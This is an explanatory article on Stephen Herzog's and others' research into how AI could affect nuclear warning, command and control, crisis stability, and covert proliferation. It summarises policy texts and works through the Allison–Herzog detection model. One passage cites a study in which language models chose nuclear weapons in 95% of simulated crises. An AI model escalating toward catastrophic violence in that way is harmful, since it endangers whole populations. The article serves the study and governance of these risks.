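# Stephen Herzog on artificial intelligence, nuclear command and control, and strategic stability

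## Herzog's work and the nuclear concepts behind it

Stephen Herzog is a political scientist who studies nuclear arms control, disarmament and proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. In recent years he has also written, usually with co-authors, about how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect nuclear danger. AI could change the risks in two fairly separate ways. Any of the nine states that have nuclear weapons might build AI into its command and control, the systems that warn of an attack and carry the leader's orders, and this could alter how leaders behave in a crisis. A state without nuclear weapons might use AI to help design one, or to hide the work from inspectors and satellites. Herzog has published on both command and control and proliferation, but much more on proliferation, which affects how much weight to give his claims on each.

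### A verification official's questions

Herzog was an arms control verification official at the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration before his doctorate at Yale, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where he now works. The Belfer Center at Harvard, where he has held several fellowships, lists his position as program manager for treaty verification initiatives. Verification means checking whether states do what a treaty obliges them to do, and nuclear verification has mostly dealt with objects and places. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put seals and cameras on nuclear material, visit declared sites and review operating records. Governments add information from their own satellites and intercepted signals.

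Inspection works best on what a state has declared. Allison and Herzog (2025) recall in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until 1991. This discovery helped produce the Additional Protocol, under which consenting states give the IAEA wider access.

Someone with this training will ask what outsiders can see of any new technology, and how soon. For AI, the answers are discouraging. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI fits badly with treaties that define a capability, limit it and monitor the limit, because its main effects may show up in the systems it alters rather than in anything an inspector could count. A missile silo with an AI model somewhere in its chain of command looks like any other silo. But AI may also help verification specialists, because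 it can sort satellite images and flag odd patterns in trade data.

Between Harvard and his present job, Herzog taught and researched arms control at the Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland. He now directs the James Martin Center's office at Middlebury College in Vermont and edits *The Nonproliferation Review*, a peer-reviewed journal that devoted a special issue to AI and weapons of mass destruction in 2026.

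### Deterrence, warning and stability

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable damage in return. Nuclear deterrence depends on the forces that would survive an enemy's first strike, which strategists call second-strike forces. Submarines at sea are the standard example because they are hard to find. Missiles on mobile launchers serve a similar purpose on land.

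Early warning is the detection and assessment of a possible incoming attack. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars track the missile, and analysts judge whether the signals show a real attack. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, so detection, assessment and the leader's decision must all happen within minutes. Good warning supports deterrence because leaders who trust it have less reason to fear a surprise attack. The hopeful case for AI in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) is that AI, if militaries implement it properly, could strengthen deterrence by improving warning and making second-strike forces more resilient.

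Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. The system has to deliver a valid order even after an attack has begun, while never letting anything else set off a launch, and these two requirements are in tension. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a US lieutenant general, starts from the view that the decision on nuclear use should belong to human leaders alone. NC3 is then the means of carrying out that decision, and Shanahan includes facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people in it. Because this list is so broad, "AI in NC3" can mean a program that schedules repairs at a relay station or one that estimates the probability of an incoming attack, which carry very different risks.

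Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Crisis stability is the part of it that concerns pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Suppose a country keeps 50 nuclear missiles on trucks that move through forests, and its leaders think ten surviving missiles would be enough to deter anyone. If a rival can find and destroy one truck in five, 40 missiles survive, and the leaders can wait out a crisis. Now suppose the rival acquires software that searches satellite images for trucks, and the leaders come to believe it can find nine in ten. Only five missiles would survive, so in a crisis the leaders have a reason to fire before they lose the rest. The rival can work this out too, which gives it a reason to strike first.

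This chain of events could happen even if the software doesn't work, as long as the leaders believe it does. The leaders could also react more calmly and build another hundred trucks. That would restore their confidence and relieve the pressure in the next crisis, but it would also lead to an arms race. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists automated target detection as a possible source of this kind of fear about second-strike forces, alongside faster engagements that leave people less time to decide.

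Stability in this sense applies to a world that still relies on nuclear threats, and part of Herzog's other research examines how to end that reliance. From 2022 to 2025 he was academic co-chair of a Harvard and MacArthur Foundation working group called Beyond Nuclear Deterrence. The AI texts are less ambitious. Shaw and colleagues list strengthening strategic stability among the aims of AI governance, which a believer in deterrence could accept as readily as a supporter of disarmament.

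### Who drives military innovation

Herzog's main CSS publication on new technology is about military procurement, not nuclear weapons. In *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, Herzog and Kunertova (2024) ask whether NATO's way of getting new military equipment still suits the equipment on offer. For decades the alliance worked from the top down. Member governments identified a threat and supported the production of a platform or capability to counter it. Defence contractors built it, and the alliance agreed standards so that its members' forces could use it together. Governments decided what they needed before it was invented, and they knew roughly what they were paying for.

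With AI, the order tends to be reversed. A company trains a model for commercial customers, and armed forces then try to work out how they could use it. Such technologies are increasingly dual-use, meaning that the same product serves civilian and military purposes. Their military value is often far from obvious at the start, unlike that of an improved radar. The article, published in the Naval War College Review (2024), describes a commercial and industrial base that has grown beyond the traditional defence contractors.

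Herzog and Kunertova argue that governments' old partnerships with the arms industry no longer suffice. They conclude that NATO must "innovate itself" by changing how it develops, adopts and standardises technology, not just what it buys. The pressure to do so comes from competition with Russia and China, both of which have a strong interest in military AI. If NATO waits until it can specify exactly what it needs, others may already have put the technology to use.

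Two remarks near the start of the article anticipate the later nuclear work. The first is that emerging technologies will probably speed up decisions and improve the targeting of precision weapons, which is the worry behind the 50 trucks. The second is that they may also help people design and make components for weapons of mass destruction, which is a worry about proliferation. The article does not develop either remark into an argument about nuclear strategy.

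Allison and Herzog build on the NATO article's point about commercial incentives. They cite it when they argue that these incentives, which are largely unrelated to nonproliferation, drive the development of tools that could help a secret bomb programme. They reason that a company with no interest in bombs can still produce something useful to a bomb-maker. To build a model that can automate spreadsheets or assist drug discovery, the company improves the model's general ability in mathematics, coding and science, and the model also gains some competence in the geometry of explosives. This assumption also shapes the Relative Advantage Index, their measure of the gap between a proliferator's ability to hide and the world's ability to detect.

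The NATO article dealt with how an alliance could acquire and use commercial technology. By 2026 the task for governments had changed, and the later texts deal with how to restrain such technology when the people who understand it best work for private firms. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments and international organisations can respond. They conclude that the companies must help shape the rules from the start. They add that the firms still need weapons and conflict experts, who can judge when a new capability poses a concrete security risk.

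The diagnosis seems to fit proliferation better than command and control. A would-be proliferator can use whatever is on the market, but governments commission and test nuclear warning systems and decide what goes into them, much as NATO did with its older weapons. A defence ministry can decline to connect a commercial model to its launch procedures, however fast the industry is moving. Commercial speed can still make it harder to decline. Shaw and colleagues note that laboratories have market incentives to move quickly and states gain strategic advantages from doing so, and a ministry that suspects its rival of going ahead may not want to wait. But the ministry can still refuse, whereas other governments have no comparable choice about a proliferator's access to general-purpose software.

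*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, another paper on emerging technology, belongs partly to Herzog's Zurich period. ETH Zurich's research repository lists it in the university's bibliography, and its first page lists Herzog's affiliations with CSS, the James Martin Center and Harvard.

### The AI texts of 2025 and 2026

That paper was the first of several works in which Herzog wrote directly about AI. He co-wrote three of the main texts. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI* page credits two more to Herzog alone: the essay *From Proliferation to Restraint*, published in the journal he edits, and the article *How Nuclear Security Can Help Bring the US and China Together on AI*, which proposes a US–China pilot project.

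| Text | Authors | Venue | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* | Allison and Herzog | *Risk Analysis*, 2025 | Will AI help states hide a weapons programme faster than it helps others find one? |
| *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks* | Herzog and colleagues (Allison Berke, Yanliang Pan, William Potter, Douglas Shaw) | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, June 2026 | What principles should guide AI companies, governments and international bodies? |
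| *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* | Shaw and colleagues (Herzog, Potter) | *Arms Control Today*, July/August 2026 | How can restraint come before a technology is hard to restrict? |
| *From Proliferation to Restraint* | Herzog alone | *The Nonproliferation Review*, 2026 | How is AI changing the politics of weapons of mass destruction? |
| *How Nuclear Security Can Help Bring the US and China Together on AI* | Herzog alone | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026 | Can AI improve the protection of civilian nuclear material against theft, sabotage and terrorism? |

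The *Risk Analysis* paper is the most technical of the five, with a formal model and simulations. Its lead author is David Allison, a political scientist at Yale, and it won a 2025 best paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis. The two *Bulletin* articles and the one in *Arms Control Today* are shorter and written for a policy audience. The two jointly written ones grew out of the Asilomar Process, a series of meetings on AI and nuclear and biological security that the James Martin Center began in April 2026.

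None of the five titles is about command and control. Allison and Herzog deliberately chose another subject for the *Risk Analysis* paper. They observe that much of the scholarship on AI and nuclear risk already deals with command systems, strategic stability and escalation, and they cite eight works on those subjects. They chose to study whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help a state acquire nuclear weapons, because they found relatively little systematic research on that question. The subject also suits Herzog, a former verification official, because verification is meant to detect secret weapons programmes.

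The joint policy pieces discuss command and control only briefly. One of the seven Asilomar principles is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. Shaw and colleagues devote a few sentences to AI in command systems and in decision support, which is software that sorts information or suggests options to a human who makes the decision. They write that it may affect how rival states interpret warnings and assess each other's behaviour. They offer no model or case study of their own for this, but cite other research, including Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), which covers weapons, delivery systems and platforms as well as command infrastructure. Lin sees real benefits from AI in jobs such as predictive maintenance and operational planning, but also significant risks, some of them inherent to machine learning.

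## How AI could affect warning, command and crisis decisions

Herzog's argument about nuclear command and control takes up four sentences in Shaw and colleagues, and two of the seven Asilomar principles relate to it. The three authors argue that AI could affect how rivals interpret warnings and each other's behaviour, and could convince leaders that they have found "a fleeting advantage or a usable window for escalation". They don't explain which part of the system would produce this belief. Other writers have gone into more detail, and an invented case helps show where their points apply.

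### A hypothetical alert, from sensor to order

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are three days into a border clash. One of A's satellites picks up a bright heat source near one of B's missile fields. It could be a launch, a fire or sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Software trained to recognise launches might classify the signal faster than an analyst could. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats this speed as a possible benefit, because it would give the leader more time to think. But there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones, and it could fail on anything the simulation left out. B or a third party could also hack it or feed it false signals. Even good software might produce mostly false alarms, since real attacks are so rare. If a real attack came once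 a century and the software raised one false alarm a decade, ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

Someone therefore has to assess the alert, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. The Soviet warning system showed incoming US missiles, and Petrov, the watch officer, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz worries that a state with great faith in its AI would employ fewer watch officers, or that a future officer would defer to the machine. An experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, whose work Horowitz cites, supports the second worry. They gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants did worse than people who had no aid, because they missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

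AI could also combine the satellite's signal with radar and other data into a single judgement. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, tests this idea against an incident in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer. Because a realistic training tape supplies all the signals that a real attack would, an AI that received only sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Only someone who looked beyond the sensors could have recognised the mistake. Shaw and colleagues refer to interpreting warnings, which includes this step, but the detailed mechanisms come from Horowitz and Lin.

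Next, decision-support software estimates B's intentions and suggests how A's leader could respond. This stage includes judging what Shaw and colleagues call "adversarial behavior". Lin considers that a poor job for AI because nobody can check an estimate of intent against a known right answer, as planners can with an AI-optimised flight path. Shanahan is more concerned about AI whose influence nobody notices. An analyst in another agency might have asked a chatbot last week to summarise B's troop movements, and a summary that exaggerated them might now be in the leader's briefing. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

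AI could also shorten the time a leader has to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons with AI-enabled guidance can cut that time from the traditional range of roughly 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Herzog has stressed how much can depend on one person at such a moment, saying in an interview for New Frontiers' *Nuclear Threats*, a Middlebury College podcast, that sheer luck or individual decisions had prevented nuclear use in several past cases. The interview isn't about AI in command systems, but it helps explain why Herzog would want a person who can refuse.

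People are also an unreliable safeguard. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes survey experiments with nearly 3,000 participants in the United States. Those who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected US troop deaths rose. If leaders react the same way, software could shift their choice by displaying expected troop losses beside the nuclear option, even if the data were accurate.

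A leader's launch order passes down a human chain of command. Lin notes that in all known systems this chain must deliver authorised orders and stop unauthorised ones. Automating it would save time but remove the last people who might notice that something was wrong. The Asilomar principles rule out such automation.

### A fleeting advantage and Ellsberg's doomsday machine

In the case so far, A fears an attack that may not be real, but Shaw and colleagues' "fleeting advantage" could lead to war without any false alarm. Suppose A's surveillance software reports the locations of nearly all of B's mobile launchers and estimates that they will stay accurate for an hour. A leader who had never considered a first strike would then have an hour to decide whether to launch one.

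The report would probably be wrong, or at least useless. Horowitz points out that the launchers would move while the orders went out, and that A would have to track and hit all of them at once across a large country while B tried to hide them. Submarines would be even harder to track, because underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. But Shaw and colleagues are writing about what leaders believe, and Horowitz gives a reason to expect mistaken beliefs, at least for a while.

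Horowitz's model has three stages. When a technology is new, users tend to expect too much of it, and automation bias is at its worst. This is when a leader would be most likely to act on an imaginary advantage. After some accidents and disappointments, users trust the technology less than they should, even as it improves, and officers might ignore a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, users' expectations come to match what the technology can do. Horowitz says the evidence needed to test this model in the nuclear domain does not yet exist, so it is a reasoned guess about timing. Still, it gives an account of when the danger should rise and fall, which Shaw and colleagues' argument lacks.

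Shaw and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former US nuclear war planner, to explain why one leader's mistake would matter to everyone. Ellsberg described the world's large arsenals, ready for prompt use, as a single "doomsday machine". Any of several governments could set it off, and none can prevent this alone. So it isn't enough for each state to be careful with its own systems, because B might keep AI out of its command system entirely and still be destroyed if A's software misled A's leader.

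The image is useful for this, but it hides differences between the governments. Horowitz expects states confident in their second-strike forces to have little reason to take risks with AI, while states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Lin likewise argues that the risks of AI depend on the forces it is used with. If A relies on missiles in fixed silos, its leader may feel obliged to launch them before B's warheads arrive, which makes a false alert extremely dangerous. Without those missiles, the leader could wait to find out whether an attack was real, whatever the software indicated. On this view, changing A's forces might improve safety more than any rule about its software.

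### The second Asilomar principle

Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) issued *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* after the April meeting. The second principle concerns human control and contains four demands.

AI must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause" the use of nuclear weapons. The first two verbs are clear enough, but "otherwise cause" covers far more, including the chatbot's summary of B's troop movements. To comply, a state would have to trace AI's influence through every system that feeds a nuclear briefing. Shanahan asks for something close to this. It would be an enormous job because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

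Humans must also be able to review and override AI outputs, even under severe time pressure. Lin shows how a state could meet this requirement only on paper. An automated chain could start with satellites and radars and end with a confident recommendation to the leader, who could say no but would have no other information to justify it. The principle acknowledges automation bias but doesn't specify what would make an override real. The 1979 incident suggests that a real override requires at least a source of information that doesn't pass through the same software and a person with time to consult it.

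Berke and colleagues also want civilian and military authorities to be able to audit the data and logic of any AI used in nuclear decision support, during a crisis as well as in peacetime. Auditing the data seems feasible if the operators keep good records. Auditing the logic is harder because, according to Lin, an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally can't interpret. A strict requirement could exclude many of the most capable models from nuclear decision support, which may be what Berke and colleagues want. During a crisis, the auditors might have only minutes, and Shanahan warns that there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

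The strictest demand is that states introduce new surveillance systems and NC3 architectures only after someone has shown that these reduce the risk of nuclear use. The demand applies whether or not a system contains AI, and keeping the risk the same isn't enough. A ministry replacing an old radar with an equivalent new one would have to argue that keeping the old one was becoming more dangerous.

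Direct evidence could never satisfy this test. Suppose the chance of nuclear use is 1% a year and a new system would halve it. Even if no nuclear weapons were used, it would take about 600 years to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was no higher than 0.5%, and the world would change in that time.

A ministry would therefore need indirect evidence. It could run the old and new warning systems side by side and compare their false alarms. It could also plant errors in drills and count how many the officers catch with and without the software. Simulated crises might help too. The European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers tested a prototype simulation of nuclear decision-making that included uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because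 no simulation can capture the whole NC3 enterprise in a real crisis.

These tests would also miss B's reaction. A new surveillance system could reduce A's false alarms but make B fear for its launchers, which might raise the overall risk. Anyone applying the tests would have to combine measurements with a judgement about B. A strict standard of proof would amount to a ban on most new systems, while a loose one would probably leave the ministry that wants a system to decide whether it passes.

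Lin offers a list of conditions that is easier to use. An application is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts, and if the rest of the system works without it. It also helps if similar commercial products exist and if there is some way to limit the worst failures. The more of these conditions hold, the better the case for using AI. Predictive maintenance meets many of them, while real-time warning meets few. Unlike the Asilomar test, Lin's conditions would let a state adopt AI just to save money or effort. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Heritage Foundation, would go further and have the US military use language models to understand escalation pathways, but opposes any cut in human involvement in launch decisions. Using language models this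 way looks doubtful under Lin's conditions, because there is very little history against which to check a forecast of nuclear escalation.

### False information in a crisis

The seventh principle calls for safeguards against using AI to create or spread highly realistic falsehoods about nuclear and biological weapons. Berke and colleagues want these measures to protect crisis decisions as well as public perceptions. In the hypothetical case, A's officers could question the alert by looking beyond the sensor data, for example by noticing that B's president was giving a speech or that B's embassy was working normally. A convincing fake video of B's president declaring war would make this check unreliable.

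Shanahan expects adversaries to try such things, including fabricating statements by political and military leaders. This is plausible because, according to AI Frontiers, US and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and shared them. Lin has also written about the information ecosystem. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) summarises an article in which Lin describes three scenarios where AI could contribute to nuclear escalation: a crisis over Taiwan, a US–North Korean confrontation, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe.

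### What Biden and Xi agreed

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the Chinese account, which Lin quotes, recorded their view that states must maintain "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the leader's decision in the hypothetical case but not the sensor, the assessment or the decision support, which include most of what could mislead the leader. The statement is nonbinding and involves only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. Lin also argues that outsiders couldn't verify limits on AI in command systems, even with very intrusive inspections.

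The United States had gone further on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and executing the president's decision. "Informing" ought to include at least some of the warning system, though Lin finds it unclear how far such promises extend. Shanahan reports that a draft of the US-led political declaration on military AI contained similar language about nuclear weapons, but the published version doesn't mention them.

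Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's commitment a valuable first step. They also report that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues, for instance on NC3 cybersecurity. The department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. This makes an automated launch look less urgent. It also suggests that Shanahan is right to look at the systems around NC3, because AI is entering those first and the Biden–Xi statement doesn't cover them.

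### Automated threats

An AI Frontiers article takes a less generous view of the statement, arguing that Biden and Xi gave up something neither would ever have considered. It argues that politicians trust their own judgement too much to surrender such a decision, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. The article discounts a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, because no real leader would give a model that role or blindly follow its advice. This seems right about open delegation, but it doesn't address Shanahan's point about a leader who doesn't know that AI shaped the briefing.

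A state may also gain from delegating launch decisions to a computer, because doing so could make its threats more believable. A threat of mutual destruction is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer set to launch automatically would do so anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 UK members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In their 2030 scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear attack if it intervenes. Some respondents read that humans controlled the Russian weapons, while others read that a computer would launch them automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

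Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. It made the members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, even though they did not on average find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians were less certain about the automated threat, and that this uncertainty may have frightened them. The effects are modest, and the survey told respondents that the system existed. A real government would have to persuade its enemies that it had such a system, and it could be bluffing.

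The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, is a partial precedent. If it detected a nuclear attack and couldn't reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to lower-level officers. Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. It was meant for retaliation, whereas the Russian threat in the survey helps an invader keep what it has taken. Schwartz and Horowitz still think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, given the risks of malfunction and hacking. They recommend stronger second-strike forces, which would give states less reason to automate. They also recommend a binding multilateral ban on automated launch, though they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify.

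## How AI could help states hide or detect a nuclear weapons programme

A state that builds its first nuclear weapon in secret needs time, because another government may attack once it finds out, as Israel did when it destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Allison and Herzog argue that AI could give such a state more time, because the commercial AI it could use to hide its work improves continuously, while governments and international agencies tend to improve detection in steps, after a crisis. Iraq's secret programme led to wider inspections. The exposure of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, led analysts to start combining trade and shipping data. Even a promising detection algorithm may go unused for years while agencies validate it and member states worry about sovereignty and commercial secrets.

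Allison and Herzog distinguish proliferation-enabling technologies from detection-enhancing ones. The first group includes 3D printing, computer-controlled machining, simulation software, and AI that can stand in for scarce experts. The second includes heat-sensing satellites, software that searches trade records for suspicious purchases, and machine learning that helps tell an earthquake from a nuclear test. The two groups don't differ completely in what drives their growth, since private companies now sell daily high-resolution satellite images, and that market also grows without a crisis to prompt it.

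The balance between hiding and detection affects what states choose to do. Allison and Herzog use three strategies described by the political scientist Vipin Narang. A hedging state builds up civilian nuclear skills and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A hiding state works on a weapon in secret, and a sprinting state openly tries to build one as fast as it can. If hiding becomes safer, some hedging states may try it.

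### The Relative Advantage Index

Allison and Herzog give proliferators a score P(t) for their ability to evade detection in year t, and give the rest of the world a score D(t) for its ability to detect them. The index is the difference:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

In 2025, P is 20 and D is 50, so the index starts at −30. The scores have no units and reflect what Allison and Herzog describe as the current consensus that detectors have a meaningful lead.

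The hiding score follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises quickly at first and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the yearly growth rate. The ceiling of 120 represents physical limits that software cannot remove, such as how fast a plant can process material. The detection score rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7. Allison and Herzog compare these increases to the arrival of environmental swipe sampling and routine high-resolution satellite imagery.

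A second formula turns the index into the probability that the world detects a secret programme:

Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 10% floor reflects the chance that something reveals the programme however well the state hides it. Above the floor, the curve is so steep that the likelihood of detection depends mostly on whether the detectors' score (D) or the proliferators' score (P) is higher. Detection is 98% likely when detectors lead by ten points, 55% likely when the scores are equal, and only 12% likely when proliferators lead by ten.

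Finally, Allison and Herzog assume that states start 0.05 secret nuclear weapons programmes a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. They reach this figure by giving each of about ten technologically advanced states a 0.5% yearly chance of starting one. As a check, they count four secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024 and drop two that began before 1991, which leaves about 0.06 a year. This count includes only programmes that somebody found, so the true rate could be higher.

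The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, R(10), is the attempt rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over those years. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one undetected attempt is P(10) = 1 − exp(−R(10)), where P now stands for a probability, not the hiding score.

### Six scenarios

In the Limited AI scenario, generative models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and enabling technologies grow at a rate of 0.23 a year, initially doubling about every three years. By year 6, the hiding score is 53 and the detection score is 55. Hiding overtakes detection at year 6.27. Detectors get their second upgrade in year 7, but it raises their score only to 59, and the hiding score is already 60.

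That leaves 3.73 years of the decade, and for most of that time about 90% of attempts would go undetected. A rough calculation gives 3.73 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.17 undetected attempts, which matches the published R(10). The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 16%.

The hiding score grows faster in the other two scenarios. With disruptive AI it grows at a rate of 0.33 a year, in line with Moore's Law and the 25 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. With transformative AI the rate is 1.19 a year, based on an estimate that some AI capabilities double every seven months. Allison and Herzog then run all three scenarios again with a detection "moonshot", a crash programme that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and steepens the detection curve. The programme might include AI-enhanced monitoring or new constellations of heat-sensing satellites.

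They also consider opportunists, two or three states that had held back but might start programmes if proliferators get far enough ahead. The attempt rate can then rise to as much as four times its normal level. The table gives the published results, and its crossing years follow from the paper's equations.

| Scenario | Year the curves cross: no moonshot / moonshot | R(10): no moonshot / moonshot | R(10) with opportunists: no moonshot / moonshot |
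|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 / 10.3 | 0.17 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 / 7.2 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.36 / 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 / 1.4 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 1.44 / 0.90 |

The crossing years, when hiding overtakes detection, show why detection spending stops being enough. The moonshot delays the crossing by four years in the Limited case and almost three in the Disruptive case, but by only about four months in the Transformative case, where the hiding score rises so fast that it passes each detection upgrade almost at once. With opportunists included, the moonshot still cuts Transformative risk by more than a third, because fewer states are tempted when hiding has a smaller lead over detection. But R(10) is still 0.90, which means a 59% chance of at least one undetected attempt.

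### What Allison and Herzog would do about it

For moderate growth, they want governments to spend heavily and early on detection. They propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative that would bring together governments, the IAEA, the test-ban treaty organisation and technology companies. It could offer prizes for AI inspection tools, build prototype sensors, and pay teams to look for new ways to evade detection so that inspectors can respond before a proliferator uses them.

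Once growth passes about 1 a year, they think other measures would achieve more. Some would slow the growth through export controls on AI models whose weights anyone can download and other limits on access to model weights. Others would reduce the reasons for wanting a bomb, for example through security guarantees to threatened states.

The model partly supports this preference, because risk is proportional to the attempt rate. A policy that halved the rate would halve the risk in every scenario, while the moonshot cuts risk by only 2.5% in the Transformative case without opportunists. But the paper doesn't model any of these policies, estimate what they would cost, or show that export controls or guarantees would work.

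The choice is also less either-or than Allison and Herzog suggest, because slower growth makes detection worth paying for again. If governments could slow growth from the Transformative rate to the Disruptive one, risk without opportunists would fall from 0.40 to 0.26, and adding the moonshot would lower it to 0.13.

### Errors in the published version

Several statements in the paper don't match its equations. The most obvious mismatch comes from a reversed sign in Equation 2, the first version of the detection formula. As printed, Equation 2 makes detection almost impossible at the start, when detectors are 30 points ahead. Equation 5, which adds the 10% floor, has the correct sign and fits the published results.

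A more consequential error is Allison and Herzog's claim that the curves never cross in the Limited case with the moonshot. The detection score stops rising at 82 while the hiding score keeps climbing towards 120, so they cross at about year 10.3, just after the simulation ends. The reported 98% cut in risk is correct for the decade simulated, but it depends heavily on the simulation ending there. Over 15 years, the same equations give about 0.39 undetected attempts without the moonshot and 0.21 with it, a cut of a little under half. Governments would need to keep upgrading detection to stay ahead for longer.

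Allison and Herzog also claim that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. The change should cut risk by about 6% in all of them, because the share of attempts that can escape detection falls only from 90% to 85%. Halving the risk would take a floor of 55%. This affects their advice, since they name raising the floor, for example by sampling more widely for radioactive traces, as one of the two most effective ways to reduce the risk.

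According to the text, the attempt rate doubles when proliferators lead by about 45 points, but under Equation 6 it doubles at about 33 points and has almost tripled at 45. With opportunists and no moonshot, the equation as printed gives R(10) values of roughly 0.19, 0.42 and 1.34 for the three scenarios, while the published values are 0.17, 0.36 and 1.44. A table presented as showing how sensitive risk is to a one-point change in the index actually shows how far each scenario's risk differs from that of Disruptive AI.

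The main result holds with or without the mistakes. The faster the hiding score grows, the less time a fixed set of detection upgrades gains.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Allison and Herzog say that the index is a heuristic and isn't meant to predict anything. They chose its parameters for plausibility, and some of those choices strongly affect the results. If the detection score started at 60 instead of 50, the curves in the Limited case would cross at year 8.3 and R(10) would fall to about 0.08, less than half the published figure. They describe their simulations as robust to the starting gap, which is true of the ranking of the scenarios but not of the probabilities.

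The model's starting point also seems too optimistic. It puts detectors 30 points ahead, so fewer than one attempt in 100,000 would escape detection. Yet Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the curve to match an IAEA target of about 90% detection, which the formula reaches when detectors lead by only five points. The IAEA largely missed Iraq's programme until 1991, and its detection has probably not become near-certain since. If detection today is worse than the model assumes, some of the risk it attributes to future AI already exists.

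Perhaps the model's biggest simplification is that detection doesn't improve in response to events. Allison and Herzog argue that crises have driven past improvements, but in their baseline the upgrades arrive in years 3 and 7 whatever happens. In reality, if a government discovered a secret AI-assisted programme in year 2, the discovery would probably prompt efforts to improve detection.

### Whether states can absorb the technology

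This missing reaction is central to Montgomery's argument in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that new tools should have little net effect on proliferation. Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, distinguishes between getting access to a technology, putting it to use, and rebuilding a weapons programme around it. States often fail at the later stages. They may lack engineers, industry, or tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people can't write down. Meanwhile, other states respond with export controls, better monitoring and sabotage.

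Montgomery concludes that the Khan network slowed proliferation overall, though it ought to be the best case for the opposite view because it supplied sensitive nuclear technology directly. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a centrifuge that its European designers had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan's version took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simpler home-grown designs. Khan's customers had the same difficulties. They also used the same parts, which gave intelligence agencies something to look for, and by 2000 the United States and Britain knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya.

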